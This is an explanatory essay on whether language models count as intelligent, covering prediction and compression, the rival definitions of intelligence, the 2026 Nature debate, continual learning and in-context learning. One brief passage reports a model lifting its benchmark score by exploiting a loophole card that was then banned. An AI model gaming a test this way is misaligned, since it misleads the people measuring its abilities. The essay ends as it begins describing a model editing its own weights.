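Matthew Mahoney had earlier proposed text compression as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can use their knowledge of the world to guess what comes next, needed about 1. Chinchilla's 8.3% is 0.66 bits per eight-bit character, which is lower than the human figure, but the Wikipedia file contains a lot of repetitive formatting, Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, and the figure leaves out the model's size. Legg and Hutter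 also doubted that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. They pointed out that a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world but little that would help to compress an encyclopedia.

### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used compression to explain why models learn so much from unlabelled data, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) notes. He made a less mathematical argument, his best known, in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Sutskever asked his audience to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to announce the criminal's name, and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that to do that well, the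 model has to have understood the story.

The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor of new novels. If the clues point to the gardener, a predictor that gives the gardener and the cook equal probabilities is imperfect, and it can improve only by using the clues in some way. If the author has hidden the decisive clue, the best possible prediction spreads the probability over several suspects.

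Sutskever's detective-novel argument is weaker for a predictor that is very good but not perfect, because the culprit's name is a tiny part of the training task. If there are eight suspects, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of 3 bits on the name. If the novel has 100,000 tokens and the average loss is 2 bits per token, the loss for the whole book is 200,000 bits, so solving the crime would reduce it by only 0.0015%. A model could therefore have an excellent score without ever identifying a murderer. Sutskever's defenders can answer that following the plot also helps to predict much else, such as who will be surprised by a piece of news, and that these small improvements add up over millions of books.

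A model can also get the name right without solving the crime. Its training data may include a review that gives away the ending, or it may have learned that the culprit is rarely the first person the police suspect. A better test would use newly written mysteries in two versions, with one clue changed to incriminate someone else. If the predicted name changes with the clue across many plots, the model is using the evidence in the story. Othello-GPT shows that training on prediction alone can lead a network to keep track of a situation, though it may do so with a collection of local rules.

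### The predictive brain

If brains also work by prediction, that would be some reason to think that prediction can produce intelligence. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, constantly predicts what the senses will report, and that this is the basis of intelligence. In support, he asked readers to imagine that someone secretly changes their front door while they are out, such as by moving the handle slightly or making the door heavier. Readers would notice the change as soon as they came home, even though they hadn't been thinking about the door.

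In *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), the philosopher Andy Clark describes a possible mechanism in which higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, and the lower levels send back only the errors. This is a form of compression because correctly predicted signals don't need to travel further.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston extends the idea to action. In his theory, an organism tries to keep its sensory "surprise" low, and he defines surprise as

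$$-\log p(o)$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability that the organism's model of the world gives to the observation $o$. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the cost of a token in a compressed file. Organisms usually can't calculate surprise exactly, so Friston proposes that they reduce a quantity called *free energy*, which is never smaller than the surprise. They can do so by revising the model or by acting. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold can stop expecting warmth, or she can put on a coat.

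A well-known objection is that an animal that only wanted to avoid surprises would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Clark answered in 2012 that animals also expect to be fed, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising. This answers the objection, but it gives the "expectation" of food the role that a desire for food has in other theories. If goals count as predictions, the claim that intelligence is nothing but prediction becomes much easier to defend but less informative.

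In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues that living things from bacteria to people are intelligent because they predict, and that language models are intelligent for the same reason. But his definition also includes influencing one's own future, which a bacterium does when it swims towards food.

These theories give only partial support to the idea that a text predictor is intelligent. The brain they describe predicts the results of its own movements and uses those predictions to act. A base model in pretraining predicts text that people have already written, so its predictions don't affect the text that follows.

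### Achieving goals

The main alternative to defining intelligence as prediction is defining it as success in action. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". A weather forecaster who is always right but never takes an umbrella has only part of this ability, because he doesn't use his predictions to decide what to do.

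Legg and Hutter compared dozens of definitions before settling on a similar one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, which chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor. The sum, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

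One of their sample environments is a playground slide. In round $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb, for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round and gets $2^{-k-1}$. An agent that always rests collects 1/32 + 1/64 + ... = 1/16, while one that climbs whenever it can collects 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 1/3. The climbing agent has the higher $V$ because it gives up a small reward in one round to get a larger one in the next.

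The formula gives a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because chess is a complicated environment with a small weighting and Deep Blue fails in all the others. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter aren't sure how well people would do, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

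The formula defines intelligence but can't be used to measure it directly, because $K$ is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value without reaching it, and they looked for a practical approximation. The weighting is more controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor because an agent that does well in simple worlds gets a high score even if the world it has to live in is complicated. Legg and Hutter also concede that changing the programming language used to measure complexity can change which of two agents scores higher.

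### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, whose ideas led to the ARC tests, objects to measuring intelligence by success at tasks, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from that experience.

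If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. Like skill, predictive accuracy doesn't measure intelligence by itself, because a system can become accurate by learning quickly or by seeing an enormous amount of data.

Legg and Hutter's formula also gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly, since an agent that takes longer to understand an environment usually collects less reward there. But it doesn't subtract anything for knowledge the agent started with.

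### Scoring a perfect but passive text predictor

These definitions differ on whether a machine would be intelligent if it gave exactly the right probabilities for the next token of any text a person might write, but had no goals and never acted.

| Definition | How the machine scores |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Perfectly on text. Its ability to predict anything else is unknown. |
| McCarthy: achieving goals | Poorly by itself, since it has no goals. It could be a large part of a system that does. |
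| Legg and Hutter: reward across environments | Poorly. It gets only the rewards that come to an agent that does nothing. |
| Chollet: efficient learning | It depends on how much text the machine needed, and on how well it picks up new tasks from its context. |

In the slide game, the machine would stay at the bottom and collect 1/16. Legg and Hutter make the same criticism of tests that only measure prediction, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

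The gap between predicting and acting can be small, though. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if she is right. A perfect predictor assigns a probability of 1/4 to no heads, 1/2 to one head and 1/4 to two. Adding a rule to guess the most probable number turns this predictor into a good player. Similarly, Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses Solomonoff's weighting to predict what would follow from each possible action, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No agent has a higher universal intelligence, and most of what makes AIXI intelligent is its ability to predict.

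However, the predictions have to be of the right things. When a text records a beginner's chess game, a perfect predictor of human text may rate a terrible move as the most probable next one. Text also leaves out much of what people know and do. In the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosopher Brian Leiter mentioned a finding that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He attributed this to their training on written decisions, which omit some of the reasons that move judges. A machine could predict every published judgment word for word and still be wrong about why the judges decided as they did.

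Under Chollet's definition, two identical machines could score differently if one had read a thousand books and the other the whole internet. But a perfect predictor would also have to continue texts in which someone explains a new game and then plays it. To predict the moves, it would have to learn the rules from the context. The best models now do this in the ARC games, using fewer actions than most people need.

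Companies use current models, which have been trained with reinforcement learning, as agents that run programs and respond to the results. These models are therefore more than passive predictors, and the goal-based definitions of intelligence fit them better than they fit a base model.

### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in which two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist answer yes. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They require breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each.

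They don't propose a single test. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment by other researchers at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, problem solving at doctoral level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
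- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers. The proofs of autumn 2026 are some evidence that models have since reached the third tier in mathematics, though people contributed to some of the proofs.

The argument is an *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the central step, which is that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

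Several of their answers to objections in effect reject a rival definition of intelligence. They answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by saying that the Oracle of Delphi, if it answered every question correctly, would be intelligent even though it never initiated anything. Under McCarthy's definition, or Legg and Hutter's, such an oracle would have little intelligence unless its answers counted as actions towards a goal. They answer the objection that models need far more data than children by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year. Chollet would say that this confuses skill with intelligence.

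They also deny that a model needs a body, since people would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent. They say that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This makes prediction central again, but a model has to predict more than how a text usually continues. It also has to predict what would have happened to the glass if someone had put it on a pillow instead of a stone floor.

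On hallucinations, they point out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one such error rules out intelligence, but it doesn't address how often models make these errors or whether they can detect them.

To the charge that models merely recombine their training text, critics of the *Nature* article added that models can interpolate between examples but not extrapolate beyond them. One reply at Leiter Reports was that this distinction breaks down when the data have very many dimensions. Suppose someone measures 1,000 independent features of 99 texts. For any one feature, a new text of the same kind has a 98% chance of falling between the lowest and highest values already measured. Its chance of doing so for all 1,000 features is

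$$0.98^{1000} \approx 0.000000002$$

so in this strict sense almost every new text requires extrapolation.

### Black boxes and artificial fruit

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply later published in *Nature*, argues that Chen and colleagues compare people and language models by their outputs as if both were black boxes, when only people are. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". In Vannacci's view, this mechanism already explains what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. Showing that a machine was intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

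No machine could pass that test, because some mechanism always accounts for what a machine does. People would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, and it would be strange to conclude from that explanation that nobody had been intelligent. Vannacci also relies on the redescription fallacy, because "token prediction" describes only what the training optimised.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point at Daily Nous. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence, including how the thing in question came about. A quick look at an apple in a grocery store is enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent years making artificial apples. Companies have trained language models on human writing, so human-sounding writing is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model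 than in a stranger. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly objects that it is circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then use those signs to test for thought.

This is a good reason to distrust the first tier of evidence, which depends on sounding human. It has less force against the expert tier and the new proofs, because imitating the style of a proof doesn't make the proof correct. Maudlin would still not accept output alone, because Blockhead's output would be just as good. On his view, the evidence would have to show that a model does something appropriately similar to what people do. Studies of circuits can supply some of this evidence, and the circuits found so far are similar to human methods in some ways and very different in others.

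Feser rejects this method. He says that the definition is circular if "cognitive tasks" just means tasks that require intelligence, and that it is too broad to distinguish intelligence from imitation, like defining gold as a yellow metal when pyrite is yellow too. He also argues that we don't need to infer whether computers are intelligent. When the magicians Penn and Teller perform a trick, we don't consider whether real magic best explains it, because we know that their methods can only simulate magic. Feser thinks we likewise know that computers can only simulate intelligence, because their programs respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning.

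Feser's complaint about the definition is fair, since a list of tasks can't by itself distinguish doing a task from faking it. His comparison with magicians is less convincing. Penn and Teller designed their tricks and know how they work, whereas nobody designed the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for "small" and "opposite" in several languages. Those features are at least candidates for the abstract concepts in Feser's own definition. Neurons also respond to the physical properties of their inputs, so his argument about symbols would rule out intelligence in brains too, unless human thought is more than a physical process. Feser believes it is, but readers who disagree have little reason to accept his conclusion.

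### Whether "human-level" is a level

Some critics accept that behaviour is the right evidence but say the models' behaviour falls short. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that high test scores don't amount to the flexible competence Legg and Hutter had in mind. In one comparison they describe, models and people often gave news sources the same reliability rating, but the models remained confident where people withheld judgment because there was little evidence. They also dismiss AI's early successes in mathematics as recombinations of known techniques applied to fairly obscure problems. That was true of some of the results at the time, but the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

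Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. This objection is hard to reconcile with their appeal to Legg and Hutter, who say explicitly that they don't care how an agent works inside as long as it performs well in many environments. A critic can test the models by Legg and Hutter's standard or for the right inner process, but failing one test isn't evidence of failing the other.

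The *Nature* article is similarly inconsistent. The philosopher Daniel Story points out that it defines general intelligence by what people can do, but says that requiring control of a body, which people can do, is a human-centred bias. The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that the question itself is flawed because human-level intelligence is a mixed collection of related abilities, so a model can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

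Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this criticism in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they argue that reducing it to a single number requires arbitrary choices. Calculating an overall score would mean listing every kind of task and deciding how much each one counts, and another equally reasonable list would rank the same systems differently. People do badly in most possible environments, such as the deep sea or interstellar space. They also have an odd mixture of abilities, learning languages easily but finding abstract logic hard.

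Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", with abilities far above human ones alongside mistakes that few people would make. If so, a model could miss an easy question and still have general intelligence, or produce a brilliant result in one field without having a person's breadth.

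## Whether a system that does not update can be intelligent

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's word "strange" suits the way current models learn. A model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need, yet remember nothing of the game the next day, because its weights normally don't change after deployment. Some researchers think such a system can't be intelligent, while others think its failing is bad memory rather than a lack of intelligence.

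### Teaching a model an invented word

Suppose a user tells a model that "to torv" means to lend someone a thing you have borrowed. The user then writes that Ana torved Ben a ladder, and asks whether Ana owns it. A current model will say no. GPT-3 could already handle simpler versions of this in 2020. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* showed it using invented words such as "farduddle" in new sentences.

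The definition of "torv" is now only in the context. It affects every later forward pass in the conversation, but a new conversation starts without it.

A program around the model could save the definition as a note and put it into the context next time. The model could then use the word again, but each time it would have only the note to work from. If the note contains only "torv: lend", the model may well answer that Ana owns the ladder.

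A developer could instead train the model on sentences that use the word. This changes the weights, so the model can use "torv" without an explanation in the context. The training may also have side effects, such as making the model write "torv" where "lend" would be right.

| Where the word is | Same conversation | New conversation | New conversation, notes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | Available | Lost | Lost |
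| Stored note | Available | Available if the program loads the note | Lost |
| Weights | Available | Available | Available |

People who say that language models can't learn usually mean that the weights don't change, while those who say that the models obviously learn are usually thinking of the context or the notes.

### Sutton's argument from surprise

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, thinks that changes to the context are not enough. He made his case in 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. Written out, the argument has four premises:

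1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in the world, as McCarthy said.
2. The world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so it has to learn from experience by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting.
3. Learning from experience requires predictions about what will happen, and a system only really predicts something if it changes when it turns out to be wrong.
4. Nothing that happens to a language model in use changes it.

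Sutton concludes that language models don't learn from experience and aren't intelligent. He says their training teaches them what a person would say rather than what would happen. He also denies that predicting the next token is a goal, because the predictions don't influence the tokens that arrive.

Patel replied that a model will predict what a user is likely to say next if you ask it to. Sutton answered that the model is only responding to a question and won't be surprised if the user says something else. Patel then pointed to chains of thought in which a model notices that an approach is failing and starts again.

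Sutton's fourth premise is true of the model's weights but not of its behaviour. Suppose an agent built on a language model expects a library to answer emails on Saturdays, and gets an automatic reply that the office is closed until Monday. It will normally change its plan and write again on Monday. The model also assigns a probability to each token of the reply, which gives a measure of how unexpected the reply was, although the software usually doesn't use it. But the change doesn't last, so if nobody saves a note, the agent will make the same mistake the following Saturday.

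Sutton's argument needs a stronger third premise, that a real prediction must change the system lastingly when it fails. He has a good reason to want this, since an agent that repeats its mistakes every week will achieve fewer of its goals. But that reason only shows that lasting change is useful, and how long a change lasts is a matter of degree. It is hard to see why a prediction whose failure changes behaviour for only the next hour isn't a prediction.

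Patel also asked about models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, since reinforcement learning seems to have given them the goal of solving problems. Sutton granted that they can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This concession weakens his claim that the models have no goals, but doesn't affect his claim that they stop learning.

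They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and that each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

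By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed said they don't object to training a model before release, and that their big disagreement is with not letting it learn afterwards. He accepts that some information can stay in the context, but thinks the weights must change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years some learn to by watching their feet, which means revising something that had been true all their lives.

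Sutton's own verdict had softened. In 2025 he said that a system without goals isn't intelligent. In 2026 he called the models' use of language an "amazing scientific breakthrough" and put it at 20% or a quarter of intelligence, though that figure isn't based on any measurement.

### Zero for long-term memory

A group of 33 researchers did try to measure the parts. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of 10%:

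| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The tests of memory storage include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday and using a format the user explained earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. In August 2026 the project's website listed only these two models, so Hendrycks and colleagues have given no comparable score for the much stronger systems released since.

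Adding the ten scores understates how much a zero for memory storage matters. A system that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that its "amnesia" would severely limit it. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part. Taken literally, that comparison would require multiplying the scores, and both models would then get zero overall. Choosing whether to add or multiply therefore presupposes an answer to whether a system that can't store memories is intelligent.

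The answer also depends on whether saved notes count as memory. An assistant can save a shopping list, read it the next day and correctly say what is on it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength, such as a very long context, to make up for a weakness. They say that looking things up in a database is no substitute for an integrated memory. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues nearly the opposite about people. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for others, so its contents are among his beliefs. A model's notes might also be among its beliefs if the model could always reach them and reliably used them.

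In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of the 33, and Hiscott expected ordinary research to close most of the gaps, but thought that memory storage needed a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested that companies might train models to be especially good at learning within the context, or update the weights during a conversation.

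### Ng's frozen model

Kei-Sing Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, denies that intelligence requires learning. For Ng, it is the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more things that fit the concept. The concept could be correct solutions to calculus problems, or pictures in the style of a certain film studio. If $S$ is the set of examples and $\hat{S}$ the set that the system produces, the system is intelligent about the concept to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ when

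$$\max_{f}\left|\,\sigma(f, S) - \sigma(f, \hat{S})\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Each $f$ is a judge, human or automatic, and $\sigma$ combines that judge's ratings of a set into one score between 0 and 1. Suppose one judge's scores are 0.95 for real solutions and 0.91 for the system's, and another's are 0.90 and 0.88. The largest gap is 0.04, so the system passes with a tolerance of 0.05 and fails with 0.03.

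Ng then imagines a language model that reliably gives correct answers in some subject. Someone freezes its weights and removes the randomness from its output. Ng says the model can no longer learn but is still intelligent in that subject, because its answers are as good as before. Ng calls what a system can do at a given moment its *synchronic* capability, and its ability to become competent at new things its *diachronic* capability. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, which on this view is a diachronic capability.

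The example can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the definition, which is generous. The definition allows a system to succeed by pure memorisation, so Block's lookup table would count as intelligent, and Ng even describes a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence. Ng is also wrong that the frozen model can't learn anything, because removing randomness doesn't stop it from using the definition of "torv" once it is in the context.

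The distinction between the two capabilities is useful even without the rest of the theory. Sutton and Ng can agree that a frozen model is competent and that its weights won't adapt later. They disagree about whether "intelligent" should describe competence or the ability to adapt.

Ng also separates intelligence from consciousness, pointing out that few people would call a calculus program conscious. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in 2025 that language models aren't conscious because they lack continual learning. Even if he is right, that wouldn't settle whether they are intelligent.

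### Henry Molaison

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. The operation reduced Molaison's seizures, but afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. When Brenda Milner examined him in 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27.

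Scoville and Milner (1957) reported in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* that Molaison scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, compared with 104 before the operation. He scored 67 on a memory test. The average on both tests is 100. He could still hold a conversation, repeat a short list of digits and follow a line of thought until something distracted him.

If Molaison was intelligent, then intelligence doesn't require storing new memories of events. This is a serious objection to the view that a model can't be intelligent because it won't remember today's conversation. In one way, a model is better off than he was, because it can use hundreds of pages of text in its context, while he lost new information within moments of turning his attention elsewhere.

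But Molaison could still learn some things. In 1962 Milner reported that Molaison had practised tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, which makes movements look reversed. He improved over three days, though each day he did not remember having tried it before. He later drew an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into after his operation, and with repeated exposure he learned some facts about people who had become famous since. So his brain was still changing in lasting ways. A model with frozen weights and no notes has no equivalent of his improvement with the mirror.

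Intelligence tests also support the conclusion, since hardly any questions require remembering something from a previous day. A definition based on achieving goals gives a less favourable result. Molaison could not live independently and needed care for the rest of his life. McCarthy or Sutton could say that the operation left his intelligence at any moment intact but greatly reduced what he could do with it over a month.

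Molaison's case therefore supports the claim that someone can think well for an hour without storing what happens during it. It doesn't show that a mind could do without lasting change of every kind. Molaison also acquired his abilities through 27 years of ordinary learning, but a defender of language models can argue that they similarly acquired theirs during training.

### Learning from the context

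The remaining candidate for learning in a frozen model is *in-context learning*, a change in behaviour caused by examples or information in the context. The definition of "torv" is one case. In another, the context contains only examples, such as "lamp 4, tree 4, sky 3, window". A model will probably continue with 6, the number of letters in "window". An induction head alone can't explain this, because the context contains no earlier 6 to copy.

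One theory is that the model identifies a task it already knows. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a good predictor of text behaves as if it were weighing up the hidden tasks that might have produced the context:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{task, context})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{context})$$

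Suppose the task is either counting a word's letters, with a probability of 0.3, or always writing 4, with a probability of 0.7. "Lamp 4" and "tree 4" fit both tasks equally well, so the probabilities don't change. "Sky 3" rules out always writing 4, so the probability of counting letters rises to 1.

Another theory is that attention can carry out a step of training inside the forward pass. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) showed how in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent is the technical name for the usual way of adjusting weights in training. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and look for a number *w* that turns the first member of each pair into the second. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of size 0.2 gives

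$$w = 0.2\,(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 2$$

so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 6. A simplified form of attention gets the same result without ever calculating *w*. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, and uses the results to weight the earlier outputs:

$$0.2\,\big[(3 \times 1) \times 2 + (3 \times 2) \times 4\big] = 6$$

Small transformers trained on problems like this behaved much as the theory predicts. It is less clear whether large language models do the same. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) pointed out that the order of the examples affects a language model's answers but not the sum above.

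Researchers also disagree about whether this counts as learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones, and accuracy on many tasks hardly fell. The models seemed to use the examples to identify the task and format, and to rely on their training for how to do the task. But Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that a favourable film review, for example, was labelled negative. Small models mostly kept to the usual meaning, while large ones increasingly followed the reversed labels. A large model can therefore pick up from the context a rule that contradicts its training.

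Javed thinks the model learns nothing new in such cases, because training had already fixed how it would respond to whatever the context contained. Training does fix this, but the code of any program that learns also fixes how the program will respond to its data. A spam filter's code can stay the same for years while its file of suspicious words grows, and we say that the filter has learned. A system learns if something in it changes with experience and affects what it does later. A language model's context does this just as the filter's file does, although the context is limited in size and usually disappears.

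### Why new training overwrites old

If a company kept training a model on its conversations, the model could lose abilities it already had, because many abilities depend on the same weights. For example, suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. It has learned to answer 2 for the inputs (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. If it is then trained to answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0), only the first weight changes, because the second input is zero. That weight rises to 3, so the network gets the new problem right but now answers 4 to the old one.

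The network could have learned both answers, since the weights 3 and -1 would give 2 for the old problem and 3 for the new one. Training did not find these weights because it used only the new example. Alternating between the two examples would have found them.

In large networks the damage can be severe, and is called *catastrophic forgetting*. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects language models. Transformer contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Molaison had lost much of the fast system, whereas a language model never had one, and its slow system does not change during use.

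The usual remedy is to train on large, mixed batches. The programming tool Cursor updates the model behind its Tab feature this way with data from many users, so some models do change while in use. Sequoia Capital's guests think this method is inefficient, because a person who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". His main proposal is to give every weight its own step size, which the network also learns, so that only the weights that need to change would move much when a new example arrives. He would combine this with *continual backprop*, which keeps adding new units with random weights during training. This addresses a separate problem, that networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new as their initial randomness gets used up. Javed says an existing model couldn't switch to these methods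 and would have to be trained with them from the start, so the cure is still only a plan for large language models.

More conventional training can already add facts to a model. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, so that no model could have read about them. Their method, Synapse, has another language model write news articles, questions and sample answers about the events, then trains the model on them. Inc. Russia reports that Gemma 3 answered 79% of the questions correctly afterwards, compared with 54% for one of the best alternative methods. The models were sometimes worse at exact numbers that people would also write down, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and looking these up in a database still worked better.

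### Practice at a board game

If notes and context can make up for frozen weights, models should get better with practice. Epoch AI tested this with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The weights stay fixed during the test, so a model can improve only through its notes and the summaries that replace older text when the context fills up.

In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played up to 30 times and did no better at the end than at the start. Scores run from 0 to 21 objectives, and an experienced player had reached 20. The models lost 2.1 cards per round to avoidable threats, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few different decks. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later, more detailed guide helped more. So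 poor notes were only part of the problem, since the models also made limited use of good ones.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's best score after eight practice games with its best score without practice. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra's scores had also jumped, but this was because it had found a card that lets a player skip much of the strategy. The best human player had found the card too, and Epoch AI banned it.

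An outside audit of the July version found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The later gains suggest that this was a weakness in how those models used their notes rather than a fixed limit of frozen weights. They also show that how much a model gains from notes depends on its weights. Newer models learn more from practice because their training made them better at taking notes.

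*EdgeBench*, from the Chinese company ByteDance's Seed team, finds faster progress on a wider range of long tasks, with the speed at which agents improve during a task doubling about every three months across generations of models. Some of that improvement could come from trying more solutions and keeping the best, which raises the score without teaching the agent anything it could use on the next task. This is less of a concern for the board game comparison, because both scores are the better of two games.

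### Models that edit their own weights

A few experiments in late 2026 let models change weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one by researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities. They gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, a set of graded practice problems in mathematics and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it.

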